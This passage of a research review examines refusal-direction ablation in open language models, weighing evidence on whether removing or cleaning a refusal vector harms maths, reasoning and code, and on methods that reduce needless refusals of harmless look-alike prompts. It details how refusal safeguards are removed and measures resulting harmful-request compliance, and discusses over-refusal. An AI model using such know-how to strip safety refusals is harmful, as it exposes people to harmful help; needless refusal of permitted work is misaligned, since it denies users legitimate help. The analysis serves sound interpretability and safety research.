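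### What perplexity and first-token divergence miss

The two control edits with the largest losses stayed within Young's limit on first-token KL divergence. To test whether this divergence predicted losses at all, he ranked 56 edited models (the 42, the four control edits and ten repeats) by divergence and by change in capability. He computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the two rankings are exactly opposite, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

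Models with higher teacher-forced divergence, which covers the whole answer, tended to lose more ability (correlation −0.48, 95% interval −0.66 to −0.24). First-token KL divergence did not predict this loss (correlation −0.03, 95% interval −0.29 to 0.24).

The first result partly reflects Young's limit, which kept first-token divergence low in all the models. A correlation is hard to detect within such a narrow range, and a very high divergence may still be a warning sign. But in the 2025 study, which had a wider range, divergence also did not predict which models lost more. Young's search-based edit gave DeepSeek a divergence of only 0.043 but lowered its GSM8K score by 4.47 points, while Mistral had a divergence of 0.317 and lost 0.15 points.

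The reason is easiest to see from the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states in its general form. The divergence between two models over a whole answer is a sum with one term per token:

D(answer) = D(token 1) + D(token 2, given token 1) + D(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

Each term after the first is an average over the possible earlier tokens. First-token KL divergence is the first term alone. An edit with a divergence of 0.10 on the first token and none afterwards has a total divergence of 0.10. An edit with 0.01 on the first token and 0.05 on each of the next 499 has a total of 24.96, but it scores better on first-token divergence.

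Teacher-forced divergence adds up in a similar way, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. At 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), the gap over a 500-token answer is 25 nats, which makes the edited model about 72 billion times less likely than the original to produce exactly that answer. Even so, each token has lost only about 5% of its probability on average, and many of the alternatives may be equally good, since a correct solution can be written in different ways.

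Even teacher-forced divergence is a rough guide to changes in scores, because it counts every departure from the original's wording, whether or not it affects the result. Gemma 2 27B had a divergence of 0.161 after one of Young's edits, and its average score rose slightly, while OLMo-2 32B had a divergence of only 0.055 after the edit that lowered its score by 4.2 points.

Perplexity has the same weakness. In a 100-token solution, a single digit may decide the answer. If an edit halves the probability of the correct digit from 0.90 to 0.45 and changes nothing else, the average loss rises by ln(2)/100, or about 0.007, and perplexity rises by 0.7%. Another digit may now be more likely than the correct one, so the model could get the problem wrong. Cristofano's method raised the 2B model's perplexity on GSM8K by about 0.8%, which could reflect this kind of damage or a harmless change in word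 choice.

Small losses of accuracy also compound when each step depends on the last. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 99% of the time completes about 90% of the calculations without error. At 97% per step, it completes only about 74%, so losing two points per step lowers the final score by about 17 points. This is an upper estimate of the loss, because real models sometimes correct their mistakes.

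Even a test with right and wrong answers can miss this effect if the model can't write out its reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, models answered 1,000 MMLU questions in at most four tokens each, only enough for a letter. The researchers tested each model unedited, with its refusal direction ablated, and with a random direction ablated as a control. Five of the six models stayed within a point of their original score after either ablation. Qwen3 32B fell from 74.7% to 72.6% without the refusal direction and scored 74.8% without the random one, a gap that chance could explain at this sample size.

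*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) instead let models write out their reasoning in full on MMLU. The paper calls average loss an insufficient measure for models that reason at length. Qwen3 8B kept its score even after several directions were removed, but Qwen3 14B did worse, which the paper could not explain. In the four-token test, an edited Qwen3 14B had scored slightly higher than the original. The longer test may have revealed damage that the shorter one missed, but removing several directions is also a larger edit than removing one.

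### Long reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on long reasoning. They tested four models that write a chain of thought before answering: Qwen3 8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and BBEH Mini, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles.

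The edited models did worse in ten of the 12 comparisons, typically losing 5–30% of their original score (a 20% loss would take a model from 50% to 40%). If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, ten or more losses would occur only about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because each model was used in three comparisons and a single poor edit would affect all three.

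The individual results are imprecise. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a fall from 50% to 40% is a difference of three problems, and the standard error of each score would be about nine percentage points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which reduces the standard error to about 3.5 points. The overall direction of the results is fairly convincing, but the size of the loss in any one model is uncertain.

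Chacón Menke and Tan's study also tested one of the four models, the 8B Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its MMLU score did not change, and its score on a shortened GSM8K fell by 3.0 points. Easier tests may therefore understate what such models lose, although the two groups used different edits.

One possible cause of the damage is how Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated the vector for these tests. They averaged activations over whole chains of thought, then subtracted the average for requests the model answered from the average for those it refused. Chains of thought that lead to refusal tend to discuss rules and consequences, while those that lead to compliance more often work through the task step by step. The vector may therefore capture problem-solving as well as refusal. If so, it is contaminated much as Cristofano describes, and cleaning it might help.

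Some of the loss could also come from chains of thought that never reach an answer. On harmful prompts, the share of unfinished chains rose in all four models, from 0.3–2.4% before the edit to 2.4–4.1% after it. A second vector, estimated at the end of the prompt, left about 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's chains unfinished. Some repeated themselves endlessly or turned into gibberish. If chains also went unfinished on maths problems, the model would score nothing on those problems even if it could have done the individual steps.

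A third possibility is that small errors add up over long reasoning. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 200 steps without error 82% of the time, but at 99.8% this falls to 67%. An edit too mild to affect a five-step word problem could therefore substantially lower accuracy on competition problems. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not ablate a random direction for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss was specific to refusal.

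This evidence has large gaps. None of the studies discussed here used MATH, a set of competition problems between GSM8K and AIME in difficulty. Young switched off the reasoning mode of the models that had one, so his results do not cover it. None of the tests of long reasoning compared a raw vector with a cleaned one.

### A decisive test

Testing Cristofano's claim requires a model that the raw vector clearly damages, because cleaning the vector cannot recover an ability the model never lost. Most of Young's 42 edited models would therefore be unsuitable. Yi-1.5 9B and the four reasoning models are better candidates, if a researcher first reproduces the damage with a raw vector.

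The researcher would then run the comparison missing from Cristofano's study and count the problems that each version solves. At the same strength, the cleaned vector might leave more refusals, in which case the researcher would need two comparisons, one at equal strength and one at equal refusal rate. If the cleaned vector preserves maths only at equal strength, it may just be a weaker edit.

Matching refusal rates also requires a reliable way to recognise a refusal. In Young's 2026 study, a count of stock phrases and an automatic judge gave refusal rates that differed by an average of seven points per model, so people should check a sample of the answers on which such measures disagree. When Young repeated ten of the edits with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points, so one edit with each vector would not be enough.

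Because both versions would attempt the same problems, the analysis should be paired. The problems that both solve, or both fail, say nothing about which vector is better. What matters is how many problems only one version solves. Suppose that, out of 1,319 GSM8K problems, 60 are solved only with the cleaned vector and 40 only with the raw one. The difference is 20 problems, or 1.5 points, and its standard error is approximately

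√(60 + 40) / 1,319 = 0.0076

or about 0.8 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give about 1.8 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, asks how often a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would arise by chance if the vectors were equally good. The answer is about 6% of the time, so even this difference would be inconclusive.

Detecting small effects would require a large test. If the two versions disagreed on the same share of problems as in this example, a researcher would need about 660 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points, and about 6,000 for a difference of one point. AIME alone is far too short, even if the model attempts each problem many times, because its 30 problems cover only a narrow range of mathematics.

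A non-significant difference from the original model is also not enough to show that maths survives, since a small test can miss a real loss. The researcher should decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, say one point, and check that the whole confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Code and long reasoning need separate tests with the same safeguards, given how badly Gemma 4 31B could do at programming while its grade-school maths stayed intact.

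If the cleaned vector let the model solve most of the lost problems again at an equal refusal rate, and the random-direction control described earlier did not, that would strongly support Cristofano's explanation. If problem-solving recovered only as refusals returned, the model probably uses some of the same directions for refusing and for solving problems.

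## Is there one refusal direction, and is it independent of capabilities?

Cleaning a refusal vector relies on two assumptions. The first is that if the cleaned vector is at right angles to a maths direction, ablating it won't affect the model's maths ability. The second is that a single vector contains the model's refusal, so cleaning that vector separates refusal as a whole from other abilities. Experiments contradict both assumptions in this simple form, but removing refusal has done little harm to most of the abilities researchers have measured.

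### Right angles and independence

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning that concepts which do not logically interfere with each other correspond to directions at right angles, so editing one should have no unintended effect on the other. This holds at the point of the edit, because if directions r and v are at right angles, ablating v does not change how far an activation extends along r. However, the next layer computes its output from the changed activation and may then add a different amount along r.

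Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used optimisation instead of averaging to find a second refusal direction at right angles to the raw refusal vector, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. They then ablated one of the two directions while running the model on 128 harmful instructions, and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer.

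Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues plot the effect by layer without giving a single figure, but they describe the raw vector as greatly influenced in two other models. Ablation shortens an activation, which by itself would slightly raise its cosine with the other direction, so measuring with cosines does not explain the drop.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, with r along the first and v along the second. If their sum is above 5, the next layer adds the excess to the first number, so it turns (4, 3) into (6, 3). If a researcher ablates v before this layer, the activation becomes (4, 0) and the layer adds nothing. The ablation itself doesn't change the first number, but after the next layer that number is 4 instead of 6.

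The effect also depends on the prompt. For the activation (7, 3), the same ablation lowers the first number from 12 to 9, and for (1, 3) it changes nothing. No single correction works for all prompts when the layer is non-linear. A linear layer could also link the two directions, for instance by always adding half of the second number to the first, but that link would be the same for every prompt, so a researcher could measure it once and correct for it.

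Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions a and b meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, a) = cos(x after ablating b, a)

cos(x, b) = cos(x after ablating a, b)

In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations, even after earlier layers have processed the edit. Adding this condition to the search yielded directions that barely affected the raw vector but still controlled refusal.

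Cristofano's regression aims only for right angles at the point where he computes the vector. A researcher could test the stricter standard by ablating the cleaned vector on maths prompts and checking whether the maths direction still appears as strongly in every later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues compared refusal directions with one another on harmful prompts, so their results do not show how large the effect on maths would be. Passing the test would show only that the chosen maths direction is unaffected, and a model's ability to do maths may depend on many others.

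### Right angles depend on the inner product

Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the inner product, the operation used to define lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one of many inner products. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that a model's training does not determine which inner product is right for the vectors at its output.

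At its last step, a language model takes the dot product of a vector l for the text so far with a vector w for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(l · w). Park and colleagues multiply every w by an invertible matrix A and every l by the inverse transpose of A, which leaves all the products l · w, and therefore all the probabilities, unchanged. Since training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, both versions fit the training data equally well.

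But the angles can change. For example, if two concepts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the text so far has the vector (2, 3), the products are 2 and 3. If A keeps (1, 0) fixed and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), the matching text vector is (2, 1), and the products are still 2 and 3. The model makes the same predictions, but the angle between the concepts has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees.

As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product. Under this measure, concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as whether a word is French and whether it refers to a woman, are at right angles by definition. They estimate it from the covariance matrix C of the word vectors:

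⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs were nearly at right angles, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this work and a related paper, reports that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Near-right angles under this measure are therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separate.

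*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more broadly that "concepts are directions" is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If the two versions in the example count as the same, then whether two directions are at right angles is not a fact about the model.

This argument applies less directly to refusal, because researchers ablate refusal in the intermediate layers, and Park and colleagues say they do not address activations there. In those layers there is some reason to prefer the ordinary dot product, since most current models rescale each activation by its ordinary length before a layer uses it, and multiplying by A would change that length. But this gives no reason to think that directions at ordinary right angles represent independent concepts. The causal inner product can't show whether refusal and maths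 are separate either, because it is defined using concepts already assumed to be separable.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They searched for several directions b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that any sum with non-negative weights would work too:

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_N b_N, with every w at least 0

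Such a region is called a cone. A cone formed by two directions is a quarter of a plane, so it contains vectors up to 90 degrees apart. To test a cone, they drew 256 vectors from it and ablated each one separately.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger cones contained more vectors that worked poorly, especially in small models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14B Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one.

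A refusal cone with several dimensions could still come from a single mechanism. Suppose later layers read refusal along one direction, midway between the two perpendicular edges of a two-dimensional cone. Each edge has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that direction, so ablating either edge would halve the refusal signal. This could be enough to stop the model from refusing, and a researcher would then find two perpendicular directions that both appear to control refusal. In a five-dimensional cone, ablating one edge would lower the signal by only a fifth, so this explanation would work only for requests the model was close to answering anyway.

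The representationally independent directions are better evidence for separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found several, each with a weaker effect than the last, and removing several together suppressed more refusals than removing one. Removing several raw vectors from different layers brought no such improvement. They acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

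A cone could help cleaning work, but it also makes a success harder to interpret. Suppose b₁ has a cosine of 0.3 with a maths direction, b₂ has a cosine of 0, and ablating either one suppresses refusal. A raw vector halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.21 with maths, and projecting out the maths direction would turn it slightly towards b₂. The cleaned vector would still suppress refusal and might do less damage, as Cristofano hopes. But it would work because the model has many usable refusal directions, and the part removed could have been as much a part of refusal as what remained.

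### Eleven kinds of refusal

Researchers usually compute a raw refusal vector from harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some covered unsafe requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others covered requests that lacked necessary information, called for something the model cannot do, or treated the model as a person. One covered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

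In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error cannot explain the differences, because when Joad and colleagues estimated the direction for the same kind of refusal from separate sets of 32 prompts on each side, the cosines between the estimates averaged more than 0.95.

But the typical cosine of about 0.5 is also weak evidence that the different kinds of refusal have something in common, because ten of the 11 directions used harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts were unrelated, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from each refusal average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5. Using a different harmless pool for each kind of refusal would show how much of the similarity comes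 from refusal.

Steering provides better evidence for a common element. Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions to the activations of three models and tested them on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. The unedited models refused half of each group. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and a 7B Qwen model, except that the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about where they started.

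They describe refusal as a single control knob, meaning that edits along different directions change it in almost the same way. But the edits were so strong that the models refused nearly everything, which made any differences between the directions hard to detect.

The directions did affect how the models refused. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify 25 refusals for each direction. When they steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 refusals cited the limits of what it could do. With the direction for crimes, 22 of 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama, where safety was also the most common explanation with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

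The ablation results are harder to interpret because the paper's figures conflict. According to the text, ablating the main safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30–50% for incomplete, impossible and similar requests. In one of the paper's tables, however, ablating this direction turned only 2–14% of refusals into answers on a combined set of harmful prompts. Ablating a direction estimated from all the kinds of refusal together had a much broader effect in every model, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a shared core.

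They also broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 components that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 components appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. This may overstate the overlap between kinds of refusal, because the same harmless prompts influenced most of the lists. Also, if fewer than 1,000 components really differed between the two groups of prompts, components with nearly tied scores would have filled the rest of each list.

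If a shared core determines whether the model refuses, and more specific components determine how, this supports Cristofano's approach to style, because subtracting style directions could remove the features that shape a refusal's wording and keep those that cause it. But some of the shared components have no single clear meaning. A language model labelled one of them "malware and doxxing requests" when given examples about crime, and "translate/transcribe attached media" when given examples of requests that the model could not fulfil. A cleaned vector built from such components would still be polysemantic.

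Joad and colleagues also compared harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, which keeps harmfulness roughly constant. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the raw vector, which comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. They conclude that the raw vector is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and is not a general refusal axis. If so, much of what remains after cleaning the vector may be harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found to be a separate signal from refusal.

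### Dormant refusal features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to study refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that some components contributing to refusal become active on a harmful prompt only when others are suppressed. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

The effect makes it harder to interpret a test that ablates only the part that cleaning subtracts. The refusal rate could stay the same even if that part normally contributes to refusal, because dormant components could compensate for its removal.

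Dormant components may also make a cleaned vector less effective than a raw one. Ablating the raw vector removes whatever any component adds along it, even if that component was inactive at first. Ablating the cleaned vector doesn't remove what components add along the subtracted direction, so a backup component could use that direction to restore some refusals. This would be most likely where refusal overlapped heavily with the capability directions.

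Prakash and colleagues also report that, in both models, most of the components their search linked to refusal had labels related to programming constructs and punctuation. If these labels are accurate, refusal uses many of the same components as code, so subtracting a coding direction would also subtract some refusal.

The labels are not reliable enough for that conclusion. A language model wrote them based on the texts that activated each component most strongly. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be due to the choice of those texts, or that the components might represent general grammatical structure. When three people assigned harm categories to a sample of components, their majority choice matched the category suggested by the activations only 13% of the time. The components also depend on the autoencoder, since two trained on the same data with different random starting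 points may share only about 30% of them.

Removing the components raised the models' loss on text slightly more than ablating the refusal direction did. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the components also representing things other than refusal. So breaking refusal into smaller parts did not produce a cleaner edit in these two models.

### A vector with fewer side effects

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the raw refusal vector with a single optimised one in seven models. They took both vectors from the same layer and ablated them in the same way, so this is close to the comparison missing from Cristofano's study. The two vectors also suppressed refusal almost equally, with success rates within 2.3 points of each other in every model. The table gives test scores before ablation, after ablating the raw vector, and after ablating the optimised vector.

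| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.3 / 52.9 / 52.7 | 30.5 / 30.3 / 29.3 | 55.8 / 47.8 / 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.7 / 74.6 / 75.0 | 34.8 / 36.1 / 34.7 | 61.1 / 52.8 / 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 / 62.5 / 66.2 | 58.1 / 55.5 / 58.2 | 52.8 / 48.7 / 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.4 / 55.3 / 56.4 | 58.3 / 56.8 / 57.8 | 46.5 / 42.9 / 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.2 / 60.3 / 59.5 | 64.6 / 64.5 / 64.7 | 57.2 / 54.2 / 54.5 |
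| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9 / 77.0 / 77.2 | 68.8 / 68.1 / 68.7 | 63.1 / 58.7 / 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.7 / 80.2 / 81.3 | 76.9 / 75.7 / 76.6 | 70.8 / 63.4 / 67.9 |

The clearest difference is on TruthfulQA, where the average loss was 5.5 points with the raw vector and 3.1 with the optimised one. On MMLU, the raw vector lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 2.6 points, while the optimised vector did not lower it. The MMLU scores for Gemma are less informative. Gemma 2 9B scored only 34.8 before the edit, compared with 72.3 in Chacón Menke and Tan's study, so the test set-up probably understated its knowledge.

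The raw vector lowered GSM8K scores by an average of only 0.7 points, so there was little lost maths performance to recover. The optimised vector raised scores by an average of 0.1 points. Each score has a standard error of more than a point, so the difference between the two vectors could easily be noise.

These results support part of Cristofano's argument. Some of the raw vector's side effects were not needed to suppress refusal, because another vector in the same place had fewer of them. But the optimised vector came from a search that penalised any change to the model's answers on harmless prompts, not from subtracting maths or logic, so it could have reduced the damage in other ways. For example, ordinary activations may extend less far along the optimised vector, which would reduce the offset problem that Marshall and colleagues describe.

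### Refusal and moral judgement

Refusal and moral concepts both involve harm, so refusal might overlap more with them than with maths. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson measured this overlap with moral concepts in OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public intermediate training checkpoints. Comparing each of three collections of text with moral content to neutral text gave three directions. These span a moral subspace, which contains every vector you get by scaling and adding the three directions.

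The raw refusal vector's projection onto this subspace was only 10% as long as the vector itself, so it accounted for 1% of the vector's squared length. Ablating the vector reduced the refusal rate from 25% to 0, while the moral judgement score stayed between 0.73 and 0.75.

In a second experiment, Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal responds to by swapping the part of the activations in the moral subspace between matched requests and measuring how much of the difference in behaviour moved with it. Swapping more of the subspace had a larger effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about that of a single harm direction. Roughly three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the subspace. This result comes from 42 pairs of requests in one model. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal did respond to broader moral content.

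The study also suggests why removing refusal might do little damage. In OLMo-3, the refusal vector was among the 10% of directions along which activations vary least. If activations have almost the same component along a direction on all ordinary prompts, ablating that direction shifts them all by about the same amount. Adding back the average component for harmless prompts, as Marshall and colleagues recommend, would then undo most of the change.

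The cosine of 0.10 is less informative than the ablation result because the directions come from different tokens. The moral concepts were readable at the tokens of the text, and refusal at the token just before the model's answer. Directions from different tokens may have a low cosine even if the model uses one to compute the other, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the design of the models favours this separation.

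At the token before the answer, activations also varied along far fewer dimensions than the vectors contain. By a standard measure, the effective number was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B. With 8.6 evenly used dimensions, two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√8.6, or 0.34. Cristofano's overlaps of 0.22 with logic and 0.18 with coding come from a different Qwen model. If activations varied along similarly few dimensions where he measured them, these overlaps are no larger than chance would produce.

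### Why studies of overlap disagree

Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about whether safety is separate from general ability. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched models' individual weights and ranks (the simple components that add up to a weight matrix) for parts that mattered for safety but not for general usefulness. Removing the parts they found weakened safety while largely preserving usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace that governed only safety and did not find one. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened other behaviour.

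The two results can both be true because the studies addressed different questions. Suppose a model refuses by first using general reasoning to work out what a request would lead to, then passing the result through a small mechanism that triggers a refusal. Removing that mechanism would end refusals and leave reasoning intact, as Wei and colleagues found. But no subspace would contain the whole process and nothing else, as Ponkshe and colleagues found. Wei and colleagues' search also excluded weights that mattered for usefulness, so it could not have shown how much safety depends on shared weights.

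In this picture, a researcher could remove refusal cleanly without finding a vector that contains all of it. The vector would only have to block a step that refusal depends on and other abilities do not. Cristofano makes the stronger claim that the cleaned vector is refusal itself, and low damage after ablation would not be enough to establish that.

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more by holding refusal-related components at high values while it answered. This also lowered its scores on general benchmarks.

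Strengthening refusal is a different kind of edit from removing it, which may explain much of the conflict. Ablation removes only what an activation already has along a direction, whereas holding a component at a high value changes the activation even on prompts where the component is normally inactive. The model may also have lost some points by refusing ordinary test questions, which would lower its score without reducing its ability. The kind of edit also mattered in experiments by Arditi and colleagues, where subtracting the raw vector did more damage than ablating it.

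The studies also differ in what they edited. Wei and colleagues changed weights, O'Brien and colleagues changed sparse-autoencoder components, and Reblitz-Richardson ablated a direction. A direction can be a sum of many components whose unrelated meanings partly cancel, so strongly editing one component could do damage that ablating the whole direction would not.

A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by ablating a refusal vector in one copy of a model, adding the same vector in another copy, and giving both copies the same maths and coding problems. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show whether the model had lost the ability to solve a problem or had only refused to. If only adding the vector caused wrong answers, the damage would come mainly from pushing activations outside their normal range. If both changes caused errors on the same problems, that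 would be better evidence that refusal and those abilities share a mechanism.

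## Can the same separation reduce needless refusals and keep the necessary ones?

A cautious model may refuse "how do I kill a Python process?" because the question resembles a violent request. Developers want to remove such over-refusals but still have the model refuse requests that really are harmful. Cristofano uses projection to protect abilities while removing refusal, and other researchers have used the same algebra to protect correct refusals while removing mistaken ones.

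### The trade-off

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) links over-refusal to particular cues that set off refusals. Models refused harmless requests more often the closer those requests were in meaning to these cues. Making a model more or less cautious in general therefore tends to change its responses to both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2's default system prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but safe. In Llama-2 7B, the prompt cut compliance with the harmful requests in JailbreakBench from 3% to 0%. But it also cut compliance with the harmless questions in OKTest, a test of over-refusal, from 59% to 39%, and lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 44.9 to 36.6.

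Needless refusals can be reduced without reducing necessary ones. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's next-token probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt, and use the comparison to adjust the probability of refusing. Across five datasets, this reduced refusals of harmless requests that resemble malicious ones by an average of 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious requests by 0.13%. Their method uses no refusal vector, so geometric methods are not the only way to improve the trade-off.

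### A vector for mistaken refusals

Wang and colleagues start from the raw refusal vector v, which they call the true-refusal vector. They then compute a false-refusal vector:

w = mean(look-alikes) − mean(harmless)

The look-alikes are harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. They project v out of w and ablate only what remains.

They also ablated each vector in Llama-2 7B without the projection, to measure its effect. The table shows how often the model then complied with 128 harmful requests and with harmless look-alikes from two public tests, OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest.

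| Vector ablated | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, hardest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True-refusal vector | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False-refusal vector, uncleaned | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False-refusal vector, cleaned | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

Removing mistaken refusals without the projection also removed nearly half of the correct ones. With the projection, the model complied with only one more harmful request than before, but still refused about a third of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

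A small example reproduces this pattern. Suppose a model refuses when the two numbers in an activation add up to more than 5. A harmful request produces (10, 0) and a harmless look-alike produces (3, 4), so the model refuses both. The true-refusal direction is (1, 0) and the false-refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). Ablating the false-refusal direction turns the look-alike into (0, 0) and the harmful request into (6.4, −4.8), which adds up to only 1.6, so the model answers both.

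Projecting (1, 0) out of (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), which scales to (0, 1). Ablating this vector moves the look-alike to (3, 0), which the model answers, and leaves the harmful request at (10, 0), which it refuses. But another look-alike at (6, 8) moves to (6, 0), and the model still refuses it. Because of the projection, ablation leaves everything along the true-refusal direction unchanged, including the part that look-alikes share with harmful requests.

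This comparison comes closer than Cristofano's to isolating the effect of cleaning, but the projection wasn't the only thing that changed. Wang and colleagues projected v out of many candidate vectors and then chose the most effective one again. In Llama 3 8B, strengthening the projection moved the best candidates to a different part of the model, so some of the benefit may come from editing at a different point.

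### Results in five models

The main experiment covered five models. The table gives compliance rates before and after ablating the cleaned false-refusal vector, along with MMLU scores.

| Model | JailbreakBench (harmful) | Second harmful set | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, hardest prompts | OKTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61.0 → 66.0 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
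| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 6.0 | 3.1 → 6.1 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.0 → 5.0 | 1.6 → 5.4 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59.0 → 65.0 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.0 → 4.0 | 1.6 → 2.3 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67.0 → 68.0 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 5.0 → 5.0 | 2.3 → 0.8 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67.0 → 66.0 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

The gains were largest on prompts like those used to produce the vector w. Compliance rose by an average of 26 points on OR-Bench-Hard, which supplied the look-alike prompts for w, but by only 12 on XSTest and 2 on OKTest. The XSTest average is uncertain because Wang and colleagues report two results for the same edit of Llama-2 7B, 57.6% in the earlier comparison and 42.4% here. The two add to 100%, so one may be a refusal rate entered by mistake.

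Compliance rose slightly on both sets of harmful requests in three of the five models. The tests are too small to measure such changes well. If a model complies with five of 100 requests, its true compliance rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

General ability hardly changed. ARC-Challenge scores fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and perplexity on WikiText rose by at most 0.2. However, Wang and colleagues had discarded every candidate vector that greatly changed the model's first-token probabilities, and they credit this filter with keeping MMLU scores stable, so the results are not evidence that the projection itself protects abilities. The only maths problems were multiple-choice questions in MMLU, and no test involved writing code.

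The projection can also be partial. With full projection, Llama-2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. When Wang and colleagues subtracted less of the overlap, the model answered but warned that this could harm the fish's health. When they subtracted still less, it gave ordinary kitchen instructions. Weaker projection also made the models comply with more harmful requests, though the increase was much smaller in Llama-2 13B. A developer can choose a trade-off between needless refusals and harmful compliance, but the range of choices depends on how much the two vectors overlap in that model.

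### An independent re-test

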